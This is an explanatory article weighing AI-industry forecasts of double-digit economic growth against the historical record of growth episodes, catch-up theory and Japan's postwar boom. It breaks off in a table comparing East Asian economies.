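# Could a mature economy sustain ten percent growth? The historical record and projections of AI-driven growth

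## What ten percent growth means and who expects it

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the United States it is currently about 2 percent a year. Several people who lead or work at AI companies expect AI to raise growth in rich countries to 10 percent a year or more. Many economists disagree. They argue, among other things, that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

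It matters who is right, because tax revenue, pensions and the burden of public debt all depend on growth. The dispute is also hard to follow, because people on both sides often use the same percentage to mean different things.

### Predictions from the AI industry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite the remark at the start of *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which disputes such predictions. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month, Amodei put the range at 10 to 20 percent and ruled out 300 percent. He was explaining why the AI industry's purchases of computing power, then growing about threefold a year, would have to slow. If computing came to make up most of the economy's output, it could grow no faster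 than the economy itself.

Amodei also expected a delay between the technology and its economic effects. His hunch was that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. He was less sure how long the industry would then take to earn trillions of dollars in revenue, and allowed for one year to, at a stretch, five. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* reports that an essay by Amodei treats sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent as plausible, a stronger claim than predicting one or two very good years.

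Other predictions go higher. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by the end of the decade. Moll and Imas quote him as writing that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers of a widely shared post to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but the words they quote don't specify how often the economy would double. Doubling every year requires 100 percent growth, while doubling twice in ten years requires 14.9 percent a year, which is within Amodei's range.

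Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post. *Musk Said AI Would Double the World Economy* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Musk's own forecast that AI and robots would "more than double the global economy in less than 10 years". Doubling in 10 years requires growth of a little over 7 percent a year, and the forecast covers the whole world, including poorer countries that have more room to grow quickly.

In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the annual meeting of the IMF and the World Bank about internal company modelling in which the US economy grows from $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). He admitted that this sounds very outlandish. The increase works out to 10 percent a year over four years, or 8 percent over five. If the $44 trillion includes inflation, the real rate is lower. The figure is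 not the company's central forecast, since Anthropic published several scenarios without picking a most likely one, and Clark expects AI to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported. Moll and Imas note that growth reaches double digits only in the scenario Anthropic labels "extreme".

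Economists have published much lower forecasts. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) reports an estimate by Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes 2023 forecasts of an extra 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and an extra 2.8 points from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. These are additions to ordinary growth, so an extra 2.8 points on top of 2 percent still leaves the total below 5 percent. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) puts the full range of published additions at 0.1 to 30 percent.

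### The terms

Real GDP (gross domestic product) is the value of everything produced within a country in a year, adjusted for price changes. Without that adjustment, GDP would double if prices doubled, even if the country produced no more than before. GDP per head is real GDP divided by population, and it comes closer to measuring how well off people are on average.

A compound annual growth rate is the constant yearly rate that would produce the total growth seen over a period. It smooths out variation from year to year. An economy that grows by 30 percent in one year and not at all in the next two has a compound rate of 9.1 percent over the three years.

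An economy can produce more by adding workers or capital (machines, buildings and software), or by getting more out of the workers and capital it already has. Economists track the second source of growth with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour. If a bakery finds a way to bake a tenth more bread with the same ovens and staff, its TFP has risen by a tenth.

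A frontier economy is one at or near the highest productivity in the world. Since about 1900, economists have usually treated the United States as the frontier. Countries behind it can grow by adopting technology and building capital that richer countries already have, which is called catch-up growth. For example, a country can electrify its villages without having to invent the generator. Harford notes that China, Japan and South Korea grew at around 7 percent for long stretches while they were catching up, but that such rates in the world's richest economies "would be something new".

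A mature economy, or developed economy, is rich and diversified and already uses most of the best available technology. The category includes some countries that are not at the technological frontier. Researchers use different income thresholds, so a country that has nearly caught up may count as mature in one study but not in another.

### The arithmetic

An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years multiplies its output by (1 + *g*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10 percent growth, that is 0.693 / 0.0953, or 7.3 years.

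| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 10 years | After 15 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 7% | 10.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 | 15.4 | 95.4 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 51.2 | 706 |

An economy growing at 2 percent a year adds 64 percent to its output in 25 years. At 10 percent a year, it adds 983 percent, about fifteen times as much, even though the growth rate is only five times as high, because growth compounds. A decade at 10 percent brings as much growth as 48 years at 2 percent.

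Harford points out that if living standards rise at 7 percent a year, people who become parents at 30 can expect their children to grow up to be about eight times richer than they are. Over the same 30 years, growth of 10 percent a year would multiply living standards by 17, and growth of 2 percent would multiply them by 1.8.

Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer a country will plausibly be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Someone who expects it to be twice as rich is predicting growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent a year for 15 years would multiply output by 4.2. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 14.2 percent over the remaining ten to reach the same level.

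### Four distinctions

"Ten percent growth" can describe very different events, and a historical example that settles whether one of them is possible may be irrelevant to another.

The most obvious source of confusion is how long the growth lasts. A single year of 10 percent growth might reflect a boom, a large new mine or a change in how statisticians count. Averaging 10 percent for a decade makes an economy 2.6 times as large, which requires building new capacity, staffing it and finding buyers for the output.

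Total GDP also rises when more people live and work in a country, even if none of them is better off. If the population grows by 1 percent, total growth of 10 percent amounts to 8.9 percent per person. A country with heavy immigration can therefore have high total growth but much lower growth per person.

Size matters because a small territory can specialise in a way that a large economy cannot. One oilfield, or one multinational's decision about where to book its profits, can transform the GDP of a small country but would barely change that of the United States. Amodei raised a version of this problem with Patel, worrying that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it while the rest of the world carried on much as before. If the booming places in a country grew at 50 percent and the rest at 2 percent, those places would need to account for a sixth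 of national output for national growth to reach 10 percent. If they made up a twentieth, national growth would be 4.4 percent, at least until the boom had raised their share.

Finally, growth rates during a rebound can be misleading. An economy that shrinks by 20 percent in a slump has to grow by 25 percent to return to its previous size. This recovery can be very fast because most of the economy's factories, roads and skills survived the slump, so it shows little about how quickly an economy can grow beyond its previous peak.

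A bet agreed in August 2026 shows what it takes to define explosive growth precisely. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) specifies that the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if US real GDP per head in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Otherwise, Moll and another opponent win. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier, so a recovery like the one after Covid would not count. "Per head" includes only humans, in case official statistics ever count AI systems in the population. The bet does not test sustained growth, because it measures growth over a single year. MacAskill would win if one year of very fast growth were followed by stagnation, but he would lose if GDP per head grew at 10 percent a year for eight years, even though average income would more than double.

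### Thresholds

Economists often call growth sustained only if it lasts at least eight years, which is long enough to outlast most booms. Growth of 10 percent a year for eight years multiplies output by 2.1. Development economists also use a slower and longer standard of 7 percent a year for 25 years, which multiplies output by 5.4. A country can meet one standard without meeting the other, because eight years of 10 percent growth may end in a crash, and an economy can grow at a steady 7 percent for a generation without ever reaching 10 percent.

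The literature on AI uses a much higher threshold, "explosive growth", which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines as an increase in world output of more than 30 percent a year. According to Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the paper, the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. At 30 percent, it would double every two or three years. The term is used inconsistently, since the parties to the 2026 bet also called 15 percent growth in one country "explosive". Ten percent is a third of Davidson's threshold, so an argument that explosive growth in his sense is unlikely does not show that 10 percent growth is unlikely too.

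### The objection as an argument

Some economists gave the lack of precedent as a reason for doubt in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Written out in steps, their reasoning looks like this:

1. No mature economy has sustained growth of 10 percent a year.
2. The past growth of mature economies is a fair guide to how they will grow with AI.
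3. So sustained growth of 10 percent in a mature economy is improbable.

Whether ten percent growth has a precedent depends on what counts as one. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, pointed out that double-digit growth has happened many times, in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea among other places. Those economies were catching up with richer ones. Excluding catch-up growth, small territories and recoveries from slumps makes it safer to claim that there is no precedent, but each exclusion leaves less evidence. If only large economies at the frontier count, the record since about 1900 is essentially that of one country.

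The catch-up cases still show that people can build factories, housing and power stations fast enough for a large economy to grow by about 10 percent a year. But a frontier economy has no stock of ready-made technology to copy. Anyone who expects 10 percent growth there has to explain how AI would make up for that, whether by inventing new technology much faster or by doing work that now has to wait for people.

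The recent record gives solid support to the claim that the past is a fair guide. GDP per head at the frontier has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years, as Davidson acknowledges, and that period includes the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Harford notes that an economist in the late 1960s could reasonably have predicted that growth in the leading economies was about to double, because more people were going to university than ever before and engineers were using computers to design better computers. Instead, US growth slumped after 1970.

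One argument against extrapolating from 150 years of steady growth is that the period is short and may be unrepresentative. Davidson finds that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, and the same Asterisk participant called acceleration on this scale "something of a historical norm". Another argument is that in every economy on record, people did most of the work that machines could not do, and their number grew slowly. If AI could do nearly all of that work, past growth rates would reflect a limit that no longer applied. If it could do only some of it, the limit would still apply to the rest, and the historical record would keep much of its value as evidence.

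Even if both premises are true, they show only that ten percent growth is improbable, and how improbable depends on the date. Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory does not limit growth to single digits, and they restrict their claim to the next 10 to 15 years. Davidson asked about any time before 2100. A reader could therefore accept the historical objection for the 2030s and still leave the question open for the 2080s.

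## How often countries have grown at ten percent since 1950

Dozens of countries have sustained growth of ten percent a year, though very few of them were rich when they started. The fullest count is in *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences* (Werker 2012), which lists every case in the World Bank's national statistics for 1960 to 2010. Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, had asked the International Growth Centre, which advises governments of poor countries, how other countries had grown faster than the 6 to 7 percent forecast for Liberia.

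His test looks back eight years from each year *t* and asks whether real GDP, *Y*, grew by at least 10 percent a year on average:

(*Y*<sub>t</sub> / *Y*<sub>t−8</sub>)<sup>1/8</sup> − 1 ≥ 0.10

Output has to reach 2.14 times its starting level, but growth in single years can fall below ten percent. Werker combined a country's qualifying periods into one episode if they overlapped or were less than two years apart. This left 33 episodes, each in a different country. He found 148 episodes when he ran the same search for growth of between 6 and 7 percent.

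| Causes Werker lists | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or minerals, without recovery from a collapse | Botswana 1963–91, Chad 1997–2008, Equatorial Guinea 1989–2010, Gabon 1966–77, Iran 1965–76, Jordan 1975–83, Kazakhstan 1999–2007, Oman 1960–86, Qatar 2000–09, Saudi Arabia 1968–80, Syria 1967–81, United Arab Emirates 1973–81 |
| Oil, gas or minerals, with recovery from war or collapse | Angola 1999–2010, Azerbaijan 1997–2010, Republic of Congo 1977–85, Nigeria 1968–76, Sierra Leone 1999–2008, Turkmenistan 1996–2010 |
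| Recovery from war, without oil, gas or minerals | Bosnia and Herzegovina 1994–2004, Lebanon 1989–97, Liberia 1992–2004, Rwanda 1994–2002 |
| None of these | Armenia 1998–2008, Brazil 1966–75, China 1977–2010, Dominican Republic 1968–76, Hong Kong 1960–68, Japan 1960–69, Macao 1999–2009, Malta 1970–82, St Lucia 1982–90, Singapore 1962–75, Vanuatu 1990–2005 |

Most episodes had more than one cause. By Werker's tally, natural resource exports drove or helped 17 of them, reforms 13, foreign aid or money sent home by emigrants 9, recovery from conflict 9, and public spending on infrastructure or human development 5. (The first two rows of the table have 18 countries because the table uses the causes he lists for each country, which don't quite match his total.) Of the resource exporters, only Botswana, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the Emirates also carried out serious reforms.

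A poor country that starts exporting oil can record enormous GDP growth while most of its people work just as they did before, because every barrel it pumps adds to measured output. In Equatorial Guinea, oil and gas made up 87 percent of GDP by 2006. A rise in the oil price shouldn't raise real GDP by itself, but it can pay for a construction boom that does.

Recovery from war can be just as dramatic. Liberia is on the list for 1992 to 2004, even though its GDP fell by 90 percent between 1987 and 1995. The episode includes part of the collapse because Werker joined overlapping eight-year stretches that passed his test. If a country's output jumped by 114 percent in one year and stood still for seven years on either side, every eight-year stretch containing the jump would pass. The country would appear with a 15-year episode, although its growth over that period averaged only 5.2 percent.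 The dates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long rapid growth lasted.

The test also uses total GDP. Population in the 33 countries grew by about 2.8 percent a year during their episodes, so 10 percent growth came to roughly 7 percent per person.

South Korea, Ireland and Chile, all famous successes, never qualify in the data to 2010, and Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore qualify only near the start of their rise. Werker concludes that sustaining a lower rate may matter as much as reaching ten percent. The data also leave out some rapid growth. The series starts in 1960, so it misses Japan's boom in the 1950s, and the World Bank's statistics exclude Taiwan, which might well have qualified.

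### Where the fast growers started

In the long-run estimates of the economic historian Angus Maddison, China had about 5 percent of US income per head when its episode began in 1977. At the start of their episodes, Singapore had about 20 percent, Hong Kong a little over 25 percent and Japan about 35 percent. Most of the other countries started lower still.

Three of the 33 started out rich, if "rich" means having at least half of US income per head: the Emirates, Macao and Qatar. In Maddison's figures, the Emirates' income per head in 1973 was about one and a half times the US level. Qatar's was already between 89 and 98 percent of the US level in 1986–91, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED series *Purchasing Power Parity Converted GDP Per Capita Relative to the United States*, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The Emirates and Qatar depended on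 oil and gas, and Macao on gambling and tourism. All three economies were small, and none was mature in the sense of being diversified.

Average conditions during the 33 episodes were also very different from those of a mature economy. Life expectancy was about 60 years, and services made up only about 35 percent of GDP. Compared with countries growing at 6 to 7 percent, the double-digit growers invested more and got far more of their income from natural resources (24 percent of GDP against 7.5 percent). They scored worse on property rights and business regulation, although Werker had data on these for only a few countries. He concluded that good institutions were not necessary for sustained double-digit growth.

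### Episodes since 2010

Guyana, a South American country of fewer than a million people, began pumping oil from offshore fields at the end of 2019. The World Bank gives its growth as 43.5 percent in 2020, 20.1 percent in 2021, 63.3 percent in 2022, 33.8 percent in 2023 and 43.8 percent in 2024, with an estimate of 15.4 percent for 2025. On those figures, output in 2025 was more than six times its 2019 level. Growth averaged 25.6 percent a year from 2016 to 2024, so Guyana comfortably passes Werker's test, even though its growth was ordinary in the first three of those years.

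Guyana took only a few years to reach an income that most countries need generations to reach. The IMF's *Guyana* (2025) describes it as the only country in the debt-relief programme for heavily indebted poor countries to have become a high-income one. The non-oil economy also grew by more than 13 percent in 2024, while the government was spending heavily on infrastructure (IMF, 2025). The IMF expects the whole economy to grow by between 12.8 and 22.1 percent in each year from 2026 to 2029, according to forecasts reproduced in *Guyana*, a profile by the Catalan trade agency ACCIÓ.

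Ethiopia, a very different addition to Werker's list, has more than 100 million people and little oil. Its official statistics show growth averaging about 10 percent a year from 2004 until the late 2010s, but it started as one of the world's poorest countries. Werker's list includes no large, diversified economy that was already rich, and neither addition is one.

### Seven percent for a generation

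In 2008, the Commission on Growth and Development identified 13 economies that had grown by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years. The commission was a group of policymakers, business leaders and scholars supported by the World Bank and several governments.

| Economy | Period of high growth | Income per head at the start (2000 US dollars) | Income per head in 2005 | On Werker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
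| Botswana | 1960–2005 | 210 | 3,800 | Yes |
| Brazil | 1950–1980 | 960 | 4,000 | Yes |
| China | 1961–2005 | 105 | 1,400 | Yes |
| Hong Kong | 1960–1997 | 3,100 | 29,900 | Yes |
| Indonesia | 1966–1997 | 200 | 900 | No |
| Japan | 1950–1983 | 3,500 | 39,600 | Yes |
| South Korea | 1960–2001 | 1,100 | 13,200 | No |
| Malaysia | 1967–1997 | 790 | 4,400 | No |
| Malta | 1963–1994 | 1,100 | 9,600 | Yes |
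| Oman | 1960–1999 | 950 | 9,000 | Yes |
| Singapore | 1967–2002 | 2,200 | 25,400 | Yes |
| Taiwan | 1965–2002 | 1,500 | 16,400 | No |
| Thailand | 1960–1997 | 330 | 2,400 | No |

Eight of the commission's 13 countries are also on Werker's list. The other 25 on his list had about a decade of very fast growth, or a rebound, but did not sustain 7 percent growth for a generation. Some of the commission's dates are also generous. China's period starts in the slump after the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrialisation campaign, so its early growth was partly recovery.

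None of the 13 economies was rich when its period of high growth began. Japan had the highest starting income, at $3,500. Six of the 13 (Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Malta, Singapore and Taiwan) kept growing until they reached the incomes of industrialised countries, and their periods of high growth had ended by 2002.

### How often growth speeds up

For AI to bring ten percent growth to the United States, growth would have to rise by about eight percentage points and stay there. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004), in *Growth Accelerations*, studied how often growth rises and by how much. They used GDP per head, and counted an acceleration in a given year if it met three conditions:

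1. Growth over the following eight years averaged at least 3.5 percent a year.
2. That was at least 2 percentage points faster than growth over the preceding eight years.
3. Output per head at the end was at least as high as its previous peak.

The last condition excludes countries that were only recovering lost output. The paper also leaves out countries with fewer than a million people, which removes many of the small territories that complicate Werker's list.

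Growth accelerations were common. Hausmann and colleagues found 83 in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992. One could have begun in any of 3,097 country-years, so a country's chance of starting one was about 2.7 percent a year, or roughly one in four per decade. Sixty countries had at least one acceleration, and 23 had two. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points and a median of 4.0.

Few of the 83 cases came close to what AI would have to achieve. Growth rose by eight percentage points or more in only ten: Argentina, Botswana, Chad, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Haiti, Jordan, Mauritius, Morocco and Nigeria. In all of these except Botswana, which had diamonds, output per head had been shrinking beforehand by between 0.1 and 3.6 percent a year, so growth rose from a lower starting point than it would in the United States. Only Botswana and Haiti then grew by more than 10 percent a year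 per head. Haiti's figure, 12.7 percent from 1990, is hard to believe because the country was under an international trade embargo for part of that time.

Rich countries had smaller accelerations. The 17 cases listed for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, include the United States, where growth per head rose from 0.9 to 3.9 percent from 1961. Portugal had the largest rise, at 4.3 percentage points. Japan reached 9 percent and Spain 8 percent in accelerations that began in the late 1950s, when both countries were well behind the leading economies. No other member exceeded 5.6 percent.

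Two of the study's findings are more encouraging for people who expect a break with the past. First, many accelerations lasted. Of the 69 that could be tracked for another decade, 37 were followed by growth of at least 2 percent a year, 16 by slower but positive growth, and 16 by decline. Second, accelerations were very hard to predict from political change, economic reform or the other usual explanations, so economists' failure to predict one is weak evidence that none is coming.

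### How quickly fast growth fades

When a country grows unusually fast, the safest forecast is that it will slow down. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, made this argument against forecasts that China and India would keep growing at their recent rates for decades. Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A country's growth in a given decade reflects both lasting strengths and temporary causes, such as a commodity boom or a burst of reform, and the fastest growers tend to be countries where the temporary causes were unusually favourable.

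The paper compares countries' growth per head in one decade with their growth in the next. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first predicted the second perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it was no help. The correlation was 0.36 from the 1950s to the 1960s, 0.34 from the 1960s to the 1970s and from the 1970s to the 1980s, 0.36 from the 1980s to the 1990s, and 0.24 from the 1990s to the 2000s. Squaring these figures shows that growth in the previous decade accounts for between 6 and 13 percent of the variation in growth. For decades further apart, the correlation was 0.15 from the 1960s to the 1990s and −0.02 from the 1970s to the 2000s.

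Their regressions imply that about 0.3 of a country's lead over average growth persists into the next decade. Average growth per head was about 2 percent a year. The forecast for a country growing at 10 percent, eight points above the average, is therefore about 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 percent a year over the following decade. Above-average growth has persisted somewhat more than below-average growth. For countries growing faster than average, the figure was 0.44, which would raise the forecast to 5.5 percent.

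Pritchett and Summers also listed 28 episodes in which growth per head exceeded 6 percent a year. The median length was nine years, barely above the method's eight-year minimum, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1 percent. Of the 21 episodes that had ended, only two were followed by even faster growth, in South Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991. None of the 28 reached 10 percent per head, although the list does not cover the former Soviet states or Equatorial Guinea. South Korea's output per head grew 8.4 percent a year from 1982 to 1991. Its population grew by about 1 percent a year, so its total growth was about 9.5 percent, and it narrowly missed Werker's list.

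Regression to the mean also makes leading economies look very predictable. Pritchett and Summers projected Denmark's income per head a century ahead from its 1910 level, using its growth rate from 1890 to 1916, 1.9 percent a year. The result was within 1.3 percent of Denmark's actual income per head in 2010. They point out that this worked because Denmark was already growing at close to the average rate, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same prediction.

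This evidence is strongest against a forecast that one country will pull away from the rest and stay ahead for decades, and much weaker against a forecast that growth will rise everywhere. The correlations measure how countries' growth rates fall back towards the average for their period. If AI spread widely, it would raise that average, and the method doesn't limit how far the average can move.

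### The odds for a rich country

Werker's 33 episodes, spread over some 150 countries and five decades, imply that a typical country had about a 4 percent chance of starting one in any decade. That base rate is of little use for the United States because it averages together countries that had just found oil, countries that had just stopped fighting, and countries where neither was possible.

The 33 episodes are also not independent. Fifteen are oil or gas booms that overlapped with the worldwide rises in the oil price in the 1970s or the 2000s. Another two, in Armenia and Bosnia, followed the break-ups of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Counting these 17 as separate pieces of evidence overstates how much they reveal about the causes of fast growth, but they do show that episodes of ten percent growth cluster when something changes for many countries at once.

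Up to 2010, no large, diversified economy that was already rich had sustained ten percent growth for a decade. The strength of this evidence depends on how many independent chances there were. Suppose 20 such countries each had one chance per decade for five decades, or 100 in all. If each chance had a probability of success above 3 percent, the probability of seeing no successes would be below 5 percent. But rich countries buy the same machines, use the same research and often fall into recession together, so their chances are not fully independent. If they are treated as a single economy with five chances, the same calculation rules out only a probability above 45 percent per decade.

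The larger number of chances is the better guide for changes a country could make alone, such as a tax reform. The smaller number is more accurate for AI, because in each past decade all rich countries had access to much the same technology. Twenty countries that all lacked a machine able to do most human work provide little more evidence about its effects than one country would.

The growth commission said more categorically that advanced economies cannot grow at 7 percent or more, because learning something is easier than inventing it. That reason is a claim about where growth comes from, so a list of past episodes can't establish it.

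## Why poorer countries can grow at ten percent and then slow down

The growth commission's point that learning is easier than inventing rests on a well-developed theory of catch-up growth. A country behind the frontier can raise its output per worker by building up scarce capital, copying existing technology, and moving people from farms into factories and services. All three opportunities shrink as the country catches up.

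### Where catch-up growth comes from

Most economists analyse scarce capital with a model that Robert Solow published in 1956. In a simple version, output per worker, *y*, depends on capital per worker, *k*, and the level of technology, *A*:

*y* = *A* × *k*<sup>α</sup>

The exponent α is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. It is about a third in many countries. Because α is below one, each additional machine adds less output than the one before. Suppose a country has the same technology as the frontier but only an eighth as much capital per worker. If α is a third, the country produces half as much per worker, and an extra machine there adds four times as much output as it would at the frontier.

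This advantage shrinks as capital accumulates. If a country invests 35 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital stock wears out each year, a stock worth two years of output grows by 12.5 percent a year, which adds about 4.2 percentage points to economic growth. Once the stock is worth three years of output, the same investment rate expands it by only 6.7 percent a year, which adds about 2.2 points. To keep the stock growing at 12.5 percent, the country would have to invest more than half of its output.

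Scarce capital can't explain most of the difference between rich and poor countries, though. If a country with 15 percent of the frontier's output per worker had frontier technology, the formula implies it would have a third of one percent of the frontier's capital per worker, and investment there would earn 44 times as much as at the frontier. Investors don't find returns like that, so poor countries must also use worse technology, or use the same technology less well.

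Poorer countries can grow quickly by copying, because a firm at the frontier has to pay for experiments that fail, while a follower can buy a licence or a machine that already works. *A Retrospect and Prospect on the Postwar Japanese Economy* (Yamamura, 1976) reports that Japanese firms signed 454 long-term contracts for foreign technology in 1950–54, 575 in 1955–59, 2,039 in 1960–64 and 3,926 in 1965–69. Copying still took work, and large firms surveyed in 1962 spent as much as a third of their research budgets on adapting and improving imported techniques. The boost from copying is temporary, because once a steelmaker has replaced an outdated furnace with the best one in the world, its productivity can grow only as fast as the best furnaces improve.

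Moving workers off farms raises output even if no job becomes more productive, because a farm worker in a poor country usually produces much less than a factory worker. Between 1950 and 1965, the share of Japanese workers in farming, forestry and fishing fell from 42 to 26 percent. If other jobs were three times as productive, this shift alone would have raised output per worker by 15 percent, or 0.9 percent a year. On the same assumption, a country with 2 percent of its workers on farms would get a one-time gain of little more than 1 percent from moving all of them.

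### How quickly the gap usually closes

Economists combine these effects in a convergence equation:

*g*<sub>i</sub> = *g* + β × ln(*T*<sub>i</sub> / *y*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the growth of income per head in country *i*, *g* is growth at the frontier, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the country's current income per head. *T*<sub>i</sub> is the income per head that its policies, institutions and investment rate would support in the long run, and it rises with the frontier. The convergence rate, β, is the share of the logarithmic gap between *y*<sub>i</sub> and *T*<sub>i</sub> that closes each year.

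In *Economic Growth and Convergence, Applied Especially to China*, Barro (2016) estimated the convergence rate, β, at 1.7 percent a year from data on 89 countries between 1960 and 2010, and at 2.6 percent from 28 countries with records going back to 1870. He argues that the shorter record probably understates the rate and the longer one overstates it, so the true rate could be the 2 percent that economists call the "iron law" of convergence. At 2 percent a year, half of the gap closes in 35 years. The World Bank's *Global Productivity* gives a rate of 1.5 percent for the most recent decade it covers, and at that rate half of the gap closes in almost 50 years.

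Neither rate comes close to producing ten percent growth. With β at 2 percent, a country at 15 percent of its target grows 3.8 percentage points faster than the frontier, or 5.8 percent a year per head if the frontier grows at 2 percent. To grow at 10 percent, it would have to start below 2 percent of its target.

The fastest-growing countries beat this rate partly because their targets rose. A country that bans private business and foreign trade may be poor yet close to its target, in which case it won't catch up. If it lifts the bans, its target jumps and a large gap opens. China seems to fit this pattern. Barro found that for much of the period before 1990 it grew more slowly than his equation predicted for such a poor country, and then grew much faster. In 2005–10 its income per head rose by 8.9 percent a year, against a prediction of 4.2 percent. He suggests that the variables in his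 equation didn't fully capture China's opening to markets and trade from about 1980.

The 2 percent rate is also an average that includes many countries where catching up went slowly or stalled. Japan closed its gap with the US faster, at about 7 percent a year. Its income per head rose from about a quarter of the US level in 1955, on Maddison's estimates, to 69 percent in 1973, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2015).

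### How long a gap can last

The size of a country's gap with the frontier limits how long it can grow by catching up, however quickly it adopts technology. If income per head grows by 2 percent a year at the frontier and 10 percent in a poorer country, the poorer country's income relative to the frontier rises by about 7.8 percent a year (1.10 / 1.02 ≈ 1.078). If it starts at a fraction *s* of frontier income, it catches up after ln(1/*s*) / ln(1.10/1.02) years.

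| Starting income as a share of the frontier | Years to draw level |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39.7 |
| 15% | 25.1 |
| 35% | 13.9 |
| 50% | 9.2 |
| 70% | 4.7 |
| 90% | 1.4 |

A country at 15 percent of frontier income has room for a generation of ten percent growth before it catches up. One at 70 percent has room for less than five years, which is short of the eight-year standard for sustained growth. To meet that standard, a country has to start below 55 percent.

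These figures are generous because they are calculated with growth held at 10 percent until the poorer country catches up. In the Solow model, growth would fall steadily as the gap narrowed.

### Japan

Japan came closer than any other large country to sustaining ten percent growth once it was rich. On Yamamura's figures, its total output grew by 9.1 percent a year in 1955–60, 9.8 percent in 1960–65, 12.1 percent in 1965–70 and 8.6 percent in 1970–73. Growth averaged 10.0 percent a year over the 18 years, raising output to 5.6 times its starting level. The population grew by about 1 percent a year, so output per head grew by about 9 percent.

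Recovery from the Second World War explains only the start of this boom, because most of the fast growth came after income per head had passed its 1940 level. The Canon Institute for Global Studies calculates that this happened in 1956, after growth of 7.1 percent a year from 1945.

The war left Japan with unusually few machines for its many experienced workers, which made investment very profitable. Yoshioka and Kawasaki (2016), in *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period*, cite an estimate that the country lost a quarter of its wealth and a third of its production capacity, but a much smaller share of its labour force. Firms could also install modern equipment without waiting for the old equipment to wear out. By 1960 the average age of Japan's capital stock was 11 years, compared with almost 15 in the United States.

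Japan invested a very high share of its national product in buildings and equipment: 28.3 percent between 1953 and 1965, compared with 23.3 percent in West Germany and 17.9 percent in the United States. Japanese households supplied much of the money by saving 18.3 percent of their disposable income between 1959 and 1970, more than twice the American rate. Even so, extra capital accounted for only about a third of growth outside farming between 1955 and 1961. Extra and better labour accounted for a little under a third, and technology and other improvements in productivity accounted for the rest.

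Yamamura quotes a contemporary assessment that Japan had almost closed the technical gap in most industries by the early 1960s. But growth then sped up, and firms signed almost twice as many technology contracts in 1965–69 as in the previous five years. Either the assessment was premature or installing the technology took much longer than learning about it.

*When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down* (Eichengreen, Park and Shin, 2011) dates Japan's slowdown to 1970. Growth per head was 6.6 percentage points lower in the seven years after that date than in the seven years before. The later years include the oil crisis of 1973–74, which slowed growth in most rich countries, so the end of catch-up doesn't explain all of the fall. But Japan never returned to its old pace. Yoshioka and Kawasaki put growth at around 5 percent after the early 1970s and at 1 to 3 percent since the crash of the early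 1990s.

### Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and China

The other East Asian booms began further from the frontier and lasted longer. Sarel (1995) calculated in *Growth in East Asia* that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than his parents had been in 1960, compared with 72 percent for the average person outside Asia.

The table's growth rates are from the episodes that Pritchett and Summers list, and most of its income comparisons are from Maddison. The investment shares for Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are from Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994), and those for Japan and China are from Yamamura and Barro.

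| Economy | Income per head as a share of the US level | Investment as a share of output | Growth per head in the boom | Growth per head afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 25% (1955) to 69% (1973) | 28% (1953–65) | 9.0% (1959–70) | 3.4% |
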